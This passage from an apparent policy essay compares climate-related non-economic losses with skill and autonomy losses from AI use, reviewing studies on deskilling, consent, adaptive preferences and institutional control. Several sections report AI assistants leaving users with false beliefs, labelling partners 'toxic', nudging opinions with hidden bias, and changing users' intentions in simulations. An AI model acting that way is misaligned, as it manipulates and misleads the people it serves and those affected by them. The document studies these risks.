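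An average over all kinds of knowledge can also mislead. Reyes-García, Luz and colleagues (2013), in *Secular trends on traditional ecological knowledge*, compared several kinds among 651 Tsimane' men. Knowledge of medicinal and edible wild plants appeared most vulnerable. Knowledge of canoe building and firewood seemed constant across generations, and knowledge of house building may have increased slightly. The review *Global trends of local ecological knowledge and future implications* found that loss was widespread around the world but not uniform. Most of the studies it covered were about medicinal and other plants, so they may not represent local ecological knowledge as a whole.

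Some apparent losses of knowledge may come from the research methods themselves. *Research methods leading to a perception of knowledge loss* (2018), on the Chácobo of Bolivia, warns of serious methodological problems in documenting a loss. For example, if an early researcher interviewed the best healers in a village and a later one interviewed whoever was at home, the village's knowledge would seem to have declined a great deal. Studies that compare people before and after they start using AI are open to the same error.

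### Specialists who already have the skill

The best-known evidence that specialists lose skill through using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* details a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study included only examinations done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (795 examinations) in the three months before the centres introduced an AI system to 22.4 per cent (648 examinations) in the three months afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

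*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises other researchers' published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. Budzyń and colleagues also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

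A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
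|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they were neither clearly better nor clearly worse once the AI was removed. Three of the experienced doctors had a higher detection rate at the end than at the start, and three had a lower one.

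The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds of finding something fell. For experienced doctors, it was 0.69 in Poland (interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 in Norway (interval 0.76 to 1.12). A modest loss (an odds ratio of about 0.8) would fit both sets of data. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths.

Timing may explain the rest, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring if a hospital planned to give up the system, but less so in a sudden outage, when doctors would have been using AI regularly until then. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with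 AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

A year-long study in radiation oncology describes more fully how such a loss feels, but gives much weaker evidence that it occurred. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed the use of an AI system that plans radiation doses for cancer patients. The 42 participants were 34 clinical specialists and 8 hospital administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and listened to staff think aloud during 52 working sessions.

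Planning became 15 per cent faster, but after a few months a senior doctor told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." One planner who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at manual work. In an informal exercise without AI, a couple of them completed a plan but took longer than they used to.

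These are mostly self-reports, with no comparison group and no systematic test before the system arrived. The researchers also added a feature during the year to discourage uncritical use, so the participants' experience differed from that of ordinary users. The study is useful mainly for showing where to look for losses. The planner who produced fewer alternatives made no errors and her plans remained acceptable, so a hospital that measured only speed and quality would have recorded an improvement.

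### People who are still learning

Testing experienced staff misses people who never acquire the skill. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones. Records of AI use can show what people produce with it, but not whether they are getting better at doing that work alone.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested the difference with nearly a thousand high-school pupils. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, the pupils were in Turkey, and a control group practised mathematics with traditional resources such as textbooks. A second group had an ordinary chat interface to the AI model GPT-4, and a third had a version designed to give hints instead of answers.

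The ordinary interface raised pupils' grades in practice sessions by 48 per cent, and the version with hints raised them by 127 per cent. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary interface did 17 per cent worse than the control group. The hints largely prevented this harm. As Fan notes, the group with hints did not do detectably worse than the control group, which does not prove that the hints did no harm.

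Adults can have the same difficulty. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study carried out at the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower (0.74 standard deviations) and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code.

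Quiz scores seemed to depend on how the programmers used the assistant. Four who had it write all their code averaged 39 per cent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. Two who let it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what anyone remembered later.

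Other trials have found gains. Fan describes one by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. In another trial, 968 participants practised showing empathy in conversation while an AI system assessed and guided them, and most measures of their skill improved by nearly one standard deviation. But Liu and colleagues found that unaided performance later fell by about 0.42 standard deviations across 1,222 participants, with the harm concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

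Colonoscopy trainees may also benefit from learning with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later independent work, though the study included only six doctors.

The results broadly fit the old idea that effort often helps make knowledge last. In most of these trials, people learned when they still did the difficult part themselves. Fan considers this a strong candidate explanation but not an established one, because researchers randomly assigned the type of AI help but not how people thought while using it. Fan also concludes that the evidence doesn't support claims about whole populations in either direction.

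Getting people to stop using AI for the test is difficult in practice. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of those told to work without AI used it anyway. Fan cites data from a learning platform where scores fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones after ChatGPT appeared. Anyone who relied on the unsupervised scores would have concluded that the students were learning more.

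### A stock of skill

A small calculation can combine the effects on experienced staff with the effects on newcomers. The model and its numbers are an illustration. Let S(t) be the average unaided skill in a profession in year t, where the average at the start is 1. Each year newcomers replace a share r of the members, and those who stay lose a share d of their skill through lack of practice. Newcomers arrive with skill q. Then

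S(t+1) = (1 − r)(1 − d)S(t) + rq

Suppose 4 per cent of members leave each year, those who stay lose 2 per cent of their skill, and newcomers arrive with half the skill that members had at the start. After one year, average skill is 0.96 × 0.98 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5, or about 0.96. It continues to fall, but more slowly each year, towards a long-run level of

rq / (r + d − rd) = 0.02 / 0.0592 ≈ 0.34

The table shows what happens if practice and training weaken together or separately, with turnover at 4 per cent throughout.

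| Yearly loss among those who stay (d) | Skill of newcomers (q) | After 10 years | After 30 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 2% | 1 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of these cases includes an incident in any year. With these numbers, lack of practice and poor training do about equal damage in the first ten years, but poor training does more in the long run because newcomers eventually replace everyone. A profession that regularly tests its experienced members but ignores its trainees would probably notice the problem late.

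The model assumes that q stays the same even as the members who teach newcomers get worse. Traditional knowledge often has no such protection, since a child can learn from an elder only what the elder still knows. Suppose instead that newcomers always arrive with half the current average skill. Then q = 0.5 × S(t), and the equation becomes

S(t+1) = (0.9408 + 0.02)S(t) = 0.9608 × S(t)

Average skill is 0.67 after ten years, close to the 0.70 in the first case, but it is 0.30 after thirty years and keeps falling towards zero. Ten years of data might not be enough to tell which path a profession was on. Textbooks, recordings and professional exams can keep q from falling with S, which is one reason to expect job skills to survive longer than knowledge that people pass on only by doing things together.

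The studies of AI do not supply values for d or q. The Polish result would imply a loss of about a fifth within months, while the Norwegian result is consistent with no lasting loss. A pupil's poor exam result after a few practice sessions does not measure what that pupil would know after years of professional training. The yearly fall in the first case comes from invented numbers, so its closeness to the fastest decline among the Tsimane' is not evidence that AI has a similar effect.

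### Occupational and cultural identity

Losing a skill can also change how people see themselves. In the radiation-oncology study, staff first described the AI system as a "teammate" or "assistant", but some later feared becoming "AI babysitters" or "button-pushers". Ehsan and colleagues call this identity commoditization, meaning that specialists come to feel interchangeable. A doctor could feel this without losing any salary or the ability to plan a treatment by hand.

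In the climate literature, work and culture are sometimes hard to separate. The 2024 UNFCCC paper describes a coffee-growing region of Colombia where coffee shapes so much of community life that it has produced a cultural identity. Growing coffee also connects people to their neighbours and the landscape. Climate change threatens the harvest and, with it, their sense of who they are. A hospital specialist who calculates radiation doses may be just as absorbed in the job, but that skill usually has little to do with the specialist's friends, language or home town.

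Occupational identity therefore seems closest to cultural identity where a whole community is built around the work, because leaving the job can also mean leaving the community. A radiation oncologist who retrained as a teacher might grieve for years, but she would keep her language and her place in her family. A grower who left the coffee region might lose daily contact with most of the people and customs that shaped him.

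The distinction has exceptions, since some professionals build their whole lives around their work and some people born into a tradition are glad to leave it. Loss of skill and loss of identity can also occur separately. A solicitor may remain proud of her profession after she has forgotten how to draft, while another who still drafts well may feel useless because nobody asks her to.

### The risk of trivialising Indigenous losses

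Comparing job skills with traditional knowledge may seem offensive. The Rainforest Aboriginal People of Queensland, for example, have lived on their land for at least 40,000 years, and their methods of gathering food and managing land with fire depend on plants and animals that a warmer climate threatens. Comparing the loss of that knowledge with a solicitor's loss of the ability to draft a lease could make the first seem less serious than it is, or the second more serious.

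The histories also differ. Many Indigenous peoples lost land and languages because governments took them by force, and they now face damage from emissions they did little to cause. Professionals who use AI have usually not lost a homeland. They often gain time or money from AI, and many can influence how their employers introduce it, though this is less true of junior employees whose managers require them to use it.

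Some language in the AI literature is open to this objection. Ehsan and colleagues write that many of the clinicians they approached saw AI as "a colonizing force" that would sideline or replace them. The phrase may convey how the clinicians felt, but it equates a change in hospital software with the conquest of peoples. A report on professional skill can describe loss of control without the phrase.

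The objection is weaker against borrowing methods. Reyes-García and colleagues measured knowledge of plants in one population at two dates and examined differences between men and women and between near and remote villages. A hospital can use that design for its staff without claiming that the losses are equally serious. The studies of traditional knowledge are valuable because they compare generations, which hardly any AI researchers have had time to do.

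Measurement can also trivialise a tradition by leaving out part of it. A test of plant uses omits what a plant means in a ceremony, and a single number for a stock of knowledge omits even more. The equation above suits a narrow skill that a profession can test, such as drafting a lease. Applied to a culture, it would average a song and a recipe as if they were interchangeable.

### New skills in place of old ones

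Another objection is that people have always given up old skills and learned new ones. Gómez-Baggethun and Reyes-García (2013), in *Reinterpreting change in traditional ecological knowledge*, observe that researchers often lament the loss of traditional knowledge as communities modernise. The Tsimane' may be abandoning plant knowledge because they think it prepares them poorly for their new circumstances. *Cultural change and loss of ethnoecological knowledge among the Isthmus Zapotecs*, a study from Mexico, notes that schools and economic development have brought material gains along with the loss of knowledge.

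Some evidence suggests that AI increases the range of skills employers want. In *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026) analysed 14 million online job advertisements from listed Chinese firms between 2018 and 2022. They conclude that adopting AI led firms to ask for more skills, including some that official occupational standards did not contain until 2022. But advertisements don't show what applicants can do. The data also end before most firms had access to chatbots that can write a report or a program.

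A new skill makes up for a lost one most convincingly when a person can use it without the old one. Someone who moves from typesetting by hand to designing websites can do the new job well after forgetting the old one. But checking an AI system's work often requires the old skill. In the study by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who used AI did worse than those who didn't, and the difference was largest in finding errors, a skill they would need to supervise an AI that writes code.

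Some of the radiation-oncology staff found ways to keep practising the old skill. One made at least one plan a week without AI. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the system's output for a free coffee. Both had learned to plan treatments before the system arrived, so they had a skill to maintain. To test whether trainees who start with the system still need that skill, a hospital could put deliberate errors into practice plans and compare how many the trainees catch with how many colleagues who trained without AI catch. If the trainees did as well, that would be good evidence that they don't need the old skill.

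## Autonomy, displacement and losses that people choose

If trainees can do a job well without an old skill, they may be right not to learn it, and many specialists who let a skill lapse think the trade was worthwhile. It seems odd to tell these people that they have suffered a loss. Climate negotiators face a similar difficulty with migration, because some people leave home for a better life and others because the sea has flooded their village.

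### From voluntary migration to displacement

Fankhauser and colleagues place human mobility on a scale from completely voluntary to completely forced. The UN climate treaty does not define "migration" or "displacement", but "migration" tends to mean voluntary movement and "displacement" forced movement. Planned relocation, in which a whole community moves under an official scheme, may be closer to either end, depending on whether the residents agree to it.

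Displaced people may lose their possessions, health and friends. Fankhauser and colleagues treat these as results of displacement, but they also count displacement itself as a non-economic loss, because it takes away security and agency, meaning control over one's location and livelihood. They argue by analogy with health, since well-being depends on both health and agency. By this reasoning, a family forced from its home by soldiers has lost something even if it ends up with a better house and the same income.

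Voluntary migration usually counts as adaptation. A farmer who moves to the city before salt ruins his fields avoids part of the harm and still decides where to live and how to earn his living. Displacement, by contrast, often shows that adaptation has reached its limit. The same journey could therefore count as a cost of adaptation for one family and a loss for another from the same village.

Fankhauser and colleagues note that planned relocation may impair agency if it goes against the residents' will, and they do not claim that voluntary movement is always harmless. They also mention trapped populations, people who cannot move at all and so cannot adapt by migrating. These people are never counted as displaced, though they may have less control over their lives than anyone who left. Counts of the displaced are the main evidence available. Weather and climate disasters displaced an estimated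 32 million people in 2012, mostly for short periods and within their own countries, but that number indicates the scale of the problem and not what each person lost.

### Four ways of coming to rely on AI

People can also delegate work to AI with varying degrees of choice. The table applies the scale to four invented cases. The pairings are illustrations, since the climate documents don't cover AI.

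| Case | Example | If the person refuses | Closest kind of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | A translator leaves instruction manuals to an AI system so that she has more time for novels | She carries on as before | Voluntary migration |
| Competitive pressure | Rivals who use AI charge half her price, so she starts using it too | She loses clients | Leaving as harvests decline |
| Employer's order | Her agency requires her to start every job from an AI draft | She loses her job | Relocation against the residents' will |
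| No human alternative | A patient wants a human interpreter, but the hospital has only an AI system | She cannot talk to her doctor | Displacement |

A translator whose language AI systems handle badly is a counterpart to trapped populations. She may lose clients to these systems even though she can't use them to keep up with her rivals, and a survey of AI users would not include her.

What a person would lose by refusing helps to place a case on the scale, but only when compared with the right baseline. A translator is under pressure to use AI if refusing would leave her worse off than if nobody had adopted it, but not if she would only miss a chance to earn more, as someone who stays in a village may miss a better job in the city.

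Pressure can exist without an explicit order. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, discuss NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted. A doctor can prescribe more than the system advises, but she then risks being labelled an "overprescriber", losing her licence and even being prosecuted. The decision is officially still hers, but Buijsman and colleagues argue that the arrangement takes away her autonomy in practice because disagreeing with the system is so dangerous.

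### The argument from consent

Most people who use a chatbot are not under that kind of threat, and this is the basis of a serious objection to counting their lost agency at all. It runs as follows:

1. People choose to use AI.
2. People who choose are the best judges of their own interests.
3. Therefore people who delegate to AI have lost nothing.

The conclusion is too strong, because a gross account would still record what users gave up. A more careful conclusion would be that users have lost nothing overall, but that requires the further premise that their choice affects nobody else.

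The best evidence for the objection comes from users. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu et al., 2026) is a study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, conducted between April and July 2025. Google funded it, and some of the researchers work there. The main participants recorded three experiences with AI in a video diary. Researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices, and spoke to twelve of them again later.

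Participants reported a stronger sense of agency more often than any other experience. Charmaine, in Singapore, believed that AI help with emails and meetings had brought her respect, faster promotion and higher pay. If she is right, she has more control over her livelihood, which is half of what Fankhauser and colleagues mean by agency. Ten hours before a meeting with investors, a chatbot failed to deliver the presentation it had promised Rhonda, a business owner in the United States. She kept using it, and said that AI had earlier helped her recognise the signs of spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

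It would be arrogant to dismiss such reports, but they can't establish that the users' agency grew. Beacock and colleagues asked people how capable they felt, but did not test what they could do with or without AI. They also recruited only daily chatbot users, which excluded anyone who had tried one, disliked the effect and stopped. Several participants were themselves unsure about the trade-off. Travis, in the United States, was delighted with the help he got analysing data, but he worried that he was "getting dumb" when he caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum.

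Perceived gains also depended on people's circumstances, and were largest among those with unpredictable lives and little support. Angela, who had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family, used a chatbot in place of the best friend who once advised her. She credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Isaac, who had always felt in control of his life, reported no gain.

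Angela chose to use the chatbot, but she had few other sources of help. Her gain may be real and still partly reflect how little help she got from people. On the scale, she is probably closer to the patient without a human interpreter than to the translator who prefers novels.

### Choices under collective pressure

A choice shows at most that a person prefers accepting to refusing, given what everyone else is doing. It doesn't show that she is better off than if nobody had faced the choice.

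Suppose two translators compete for the same clients. Each enjoys translating by hand enough to give up £10,000 a year for it. If only one of them uses AI, she works faster and takes £15,000 a year of business from the other. If both use it, they share the clients as before. The table shows how much better or worse off each would be than in a world without AI. The figures are invented.

| | Bea works by hand | Bea uses AI |
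|---|---|---|
| **Ana works by hand** | Ana 0, Bea 0 | Ana −£15,000, Bea +£5,000 |
| **Ana uses AI** | Ana +£5,000, Bea −£15,000 | Ana −£10,000, Bea −£10,000 |

Ana does better with AI whatever Bea does. If Bea works by hand, Ana gains £5,000 instead of nothing, and if Bea uses AI, Ana loses £10,000 instead of £15,000. The same is true of Bea, so both use AI and both end up £10,000 worse off. Neither has misjudged her own interests. Both would welcome a rule that stopped them both from using AI, although neither would stop alone.

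The table leaves out the clients, who get their translations sooner and may value that at more than £20,000. Society as a whole may therefore not have lost, despite the collective pressure. But because of that pressure, Ana's willingness to use AI is no evidence that she has lost nothing.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) suggests that before people have to compete with autonomous AI systems, they will compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams are more efficient, they could displace people working alone, even when what the teams produce reflects human values less well. This is a prediction, not a finding. Social pressure can also discourage people from using AI. Dagmar, a lawyer in the study by Beacock and colleagues, feared people would think she was lazy if they learned she used it.

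A survey could separate free choice from collective pressure by asking people whether they would stop using AI if everyone else carried on, and whether they would prefer everyone in their trade to stop. Ana would answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Someone who answered no to both would be a much better example for the consent objection.

### Whether users are the best judges

Even without pressure from others, people sometimes regret what they choose. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's AI assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. One AI model removed conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of risk:

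- the conversation could give the user false beliefs about reality;
- the user lets the AI make moral judgments;
- the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to an estranged brother.

Sharma and colleagues call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what a person really values or does next. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those on health, and less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

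They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent messages that the AI drafted for them and immediately regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". There was no sign that anyone had made a moral judgment against their own values, but such a judgment would be nearly impossible to see in a single conversation.

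These are shares of conversations, not of people, and they come from one company's product. The AI ratings fell within one level of a human's rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but this was a lenient check. On a four-level scale, a system that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level for all but the severe cases. The figures are best read as rough estimates, but if they are even roughly right, most conversations give no reason to doubt the user's judgment.

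The results on user satisfaction are a bigger problem for the consent objection. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. People appear to give lower ratings out of regret only when they notice that something has gone wrong, so someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy, for example, is likely to be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it.

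Sharma and colleagues acknowledge another explanation: many people may like to defer to someone else. They don't regard deference as bad in itself, since children defer to parents and patients to doctors. Users who rate conversations may also be unusual. But a positive rating is weak evidence that a conversation served the user's interests, because users tend to like the conversations in which they are most mistaken.

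### Preferences that adapt to dependence

Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that people have adjusted to fit what they can get. An example is the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If people who rely on AI stop wanting to do things for themselves, their contentment may be a result of the loss rather than evidence that nothing was lost.

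People can easily mistake a change in ability for a change in preference. For example, a woman writes to her sister every month. A letter takes her 30 minutes by hand and 10 minutes with AI, and she is willing to spend up to 25 extra minutes to use her own words. The extra time is only 20 minutes, so she writes the letter herself. Then she falls ill and uses AI for a year. When she recovers, she is out of practice and a letter takes her an hour by hand. The extra time is now 50 minutes, so she keeps using AI.

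Her preferences have not changed. If a writing course brought her back to 30 minutes, she would write her own letters again. But suppose that during that year she also came to care less about using her own words, and would spend only 5 extra minutes on it. Then she would keep using AI even after the course.

Offering people a chance to regain a skill would therefore show whether lack of practice keeps them dependent, but not whether those who decline have adapted to dependence or sincerely changed their minds. Buijsman and colleagues propose a condition that may help. At a minimum, they say, people must be able to become aware of a change in their values, because otherwise they can't judge whether the change fits the kind of person they are. If the woman can say that letters once mattered more to her, and that she is happy they no longer do, it would be presumptuous to call her new preference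 a symptom of dependence.

AI can change people's opinions without their awareness. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI system that favoured one side. They were more likely than a control group to favour that side in their posts and to express similar opinions in a survey afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their own view, compared with 30 per cent when it contradicted their view. The experiment concerned one opinion over a short time, so it does not show that people come to prefer dependence. Buijsman and colleagues also cite more relevant studies, in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI. This loss of confidence gives doctors more reason to ask the system again.

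Much AI safety research aimed to build systems that do what people intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, objected that such a system can also change what people intend, and that this may be the easiest way to satisfy them. In their simulations, an AI system that could affect a person's values drastically changed that person's goals, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They called for a new field, "agency foundations", and argued that designers should penalise loss of agency separately instead of assuming that satisfied users still have agency.

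The simulated people were far simpler than real ones, so the result shows only that the effect is possible. Mitelut and colleagues propose a remedy in which AI systems, not humans, must increasingly judge whether an interaction preserves human agency. This is uncomfortable because it would delegate one of the judgments people have most reason to keep.

How much adaptive preferences matter depends on the system of value. In a welfare system, a dependent user who is content is doing well, largely regardless of how she became content. In a well-being system, she may still have too little control over her own affairs, however she feels.

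### People who did not choose

Even when a choice is free and well informed, other people can lose something because of it. Sharma and colleagues found groups of conversations in which the AI labelled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave. The partners had no chance to give their side. When conversations risked giving users false beliefs, the most common subject was other people's thoughts and motives.

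These cases are hard to judge from outside. Sarah, a participant in the study by Beacock and colleagues, said AI helped her leave an unfaithful boyfriend, and the researchers list this among the benefits that users reported. A conversation that led to a similar break-up might have received a "severe" rating in the research by Sharma and colleagues. Which description is correct depends on what the boyfriend did, and a transcript contains only one person's account of that.

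Patients also live with systems they did not choose. NarxCare examines a person's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. The owner of a sick dog may therefore look like an addict, and her doctor may be afraid to disagree with the system. Trainees also do not choose to miss out on practice when senior staff delegate work to AI.

Many separate choices can also remove an option for everyone. If nine in ten of a bank's customers prefer its chatbot, the bank may close its telephone line because so few people call. The remaining customers lose the line without having agreed to it, much as villagers who stay behind lose their school when most of their neighbours choose to leave.

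Users have not necessarily done anything wrong when their choices affect others, since nearly every choice affects someone. People who move away from a village are not normally to blame when its school closes. But those who stay still lose the school, and the consent of those who left doesn't cancel that loss. An assessor who asked only users whether they were satisfied would miss such losses to other people.

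### When a user asks the AI to decide

If people want to hand over a decision, respecting their choice seems to conflict with protecting their autonomy. AI developers have to resolve this conflict whenever a user asks a chatbot whether to quit a job.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 AI models handle this and similar requests. It covers six behaviours that the researchers expect to support human agency. For each behaviour, an AI model wrote 500 test messages from imaginary users. Another AI model marked every answer out of ten, with deductions for specific faults. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

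| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for essential information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting an unusual value instead of steering the user towards, say, money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim unprompted | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
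| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become, for example, the user's romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The test of important decisions penalizes a model that simply decides for the user, even with the user's consent. Each imaginary user asks the AI to make the decision, says that he or she will act on the answer, and gives a reason for not wanting to decide alone, such as stress. In the test of value manipulation, by contrast, a model scores well by going along with a preference that most people would find eccentric. So Sturgeon and colleagues respect what users value but not their wish to let a chatbot choose for them. One can defend that combination, because someone who hands over a single decision may not intend to give up control of what follows from it. But it is a moral position, and a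 different one would produce different scores.

Companies seem to take different positions too. On important decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent and xAI's 17.8 per cent. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1 per cent.

The results also bear on whether people choose the AI they end up with. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 per cent on maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models that followed scored between 12 and 24 per cent. Someone who chose the earlier assistant partly for those boundaries would have found its successor quite different. Users can often switch to another product, but they rarely have a say in how a company changes the one they use.

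To check the marking, 468 people rated 900 of the answers. The AI marker's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32, which suggests that people have no settled view for a machine to match. All the messages were in English, and each conversation ended after one reply. The newest models in the test date from 2025, and companies have since released newer ones. More importantly, the scores cover only what AI systems write, and nobody measured whether real users gained or lost agency as a result.

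### Losing autonomy over code and over values

People who care about autonomy can accept some kinds of delegation. Buijsman and colleagues divide autonomy into competence, the ability to make sound decisions and carry them out, and authenticity, which requires that a person's values are their own. Both can vary from one area of life to another, so a person may lose autonomy at work while keeping it at home.

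Their example of a possibly harmless loss is a programmer who gradually becomes less able to write code alone. If she produces better code with AI than she ever did without it, she has given up autonomy in one task but may have gained more autonomy over what she is trying to achieve. They consider it much more problematic to lose autonomy in making decisions or control over one's values.

A good reason to treat the two differently is that people use their values to judge whether an exchange was worthwhile. The programmer can compare her old and new work and decide by her own standards whether she is better off. If AI has changed those standards without her awareness, she can no longer rely on that comparison. Buijsman and colleagues add that a change in values is harder to detect and repair, while competence may sometimes return as soon as the AI is gone.

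That last claim may be too optimistic. They themselves cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which a biased AI system helped people classify medical images. The participants made more errors in line with the bias and continued to do so in a second task without AI. The researchers tested only one such task, so the effect may have been brief.

Sharma and colleagues draw a similar line. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values, or to act on those values. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is therefore not disempowered. But they define disempowerment by what happens in a particular situation rather than by what a person is capable of. On that definition, the ship's officer who can't navigate without a satellite signal would be disempowered only once someone jams it. If agency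 is a capacity, she lost some of it years earlier, when she still had time to practise.

The line between coding and values can also be hard to find. A programmer might ask an AI system to write the software that ranks families on a council's housing list. The AI system has to define a household, and its definition might leave out a grandmother who lives with her family for half the year. The programmer thinks she has delegated only the coding. But the family drops down the list because of a decision about who counts as part of a household, and no one at the council knows that this decision had to be made.

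## Institutional control compared with territory and self-government

The council in that example still has full legal power over its housing list. Councillors could vote to change what counts as a household if they knew that the software defined it. Some communities that are losing land to climate change similarly hold powers they cannot use.

### Territory and habitability

Territory is listed among the non-economic losses even though land has a market in most countries. Fankhauser and colleagues accept that much of what a territory provides is economic, such as crops, building plots and resources from the surrounding sea, but they identify two benefits that nobody trades. One is sovereignty, the ability of the society that controls a territory to govern itself. The other is a sense of place, the importance that an individual attaches to an area as part of who they are.

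Sovereignty and a sense of place are both unique to their setting and hard to compare with anything else, so one suggestion is simply to recognise when people have lost a territory or are about to. A sense of place differs so much from person to person that an assessor may be able to say only that its loss is likely. Losing the ability to govern itself violates a people's right to self-determination, and no metric is needed beyond that violation. Some researchers have proposed the loss of sovereignty by atoll countries as the threshold at which climate change becomes "dangerous".

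The 2024 UNFCCC paper describes territory as a place under the jurisdiction of any politically organised group with some power to govern itself, which includes more than states. A few countries, including Tuvalu and Kiribati, could lose all their land, but partial losses will be far more common. In Uganda, for example, floods and altered weather are widening the River Semliki and changing its course, so local farmers are losing land across the border to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, even though the soil may be as fertile as before.

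The paper treats the loss of habitability separately. Many coasts will probably become uninhabitable long before the sea permanently covers them, because salt gets into wells and storms cut off roads. A government could keep full jurisdiction over a place where nobody can live. Habitability also depends partly on what residents find acceptable, and people sometimes want to leave before a place reaches any physical limit.

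The Fijian village of Vunidogoloa shows that a community can lose much of its sense of place while keeping much of what Fankhauser and colleagues call sovereignty, in this case at the level of a village. Villagers first planned to move in 1956, but nobody acted on the plans until 2006, partly because some elders did not want to leave their ancestral ground. By then sea walls had failed to keep the water out. The village moved within its own customary land, so it did not have to give up its land rights or settle among strangers. The villagers still felt lasting grief and a loss of identity and belonging.

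Other relocations have damaged self-government. Studies cited in the UNFCCC paper found that government-ordered moves can leave communities with fewer choices and undermine their traditional structures. The paper also lists loss of political representation among the known problems. Fiji's policy now gives communities a right to refuse relocation.

Comparing institutional control to jurisdiction and habitability is useful, but only as an illustration. The council's legal authority over its housing list is like jurisdiction, and its practical ability to understand and change the list is like habitability. The council can lose that ability while keeping all of its legal authority.

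### Why institutions serve people

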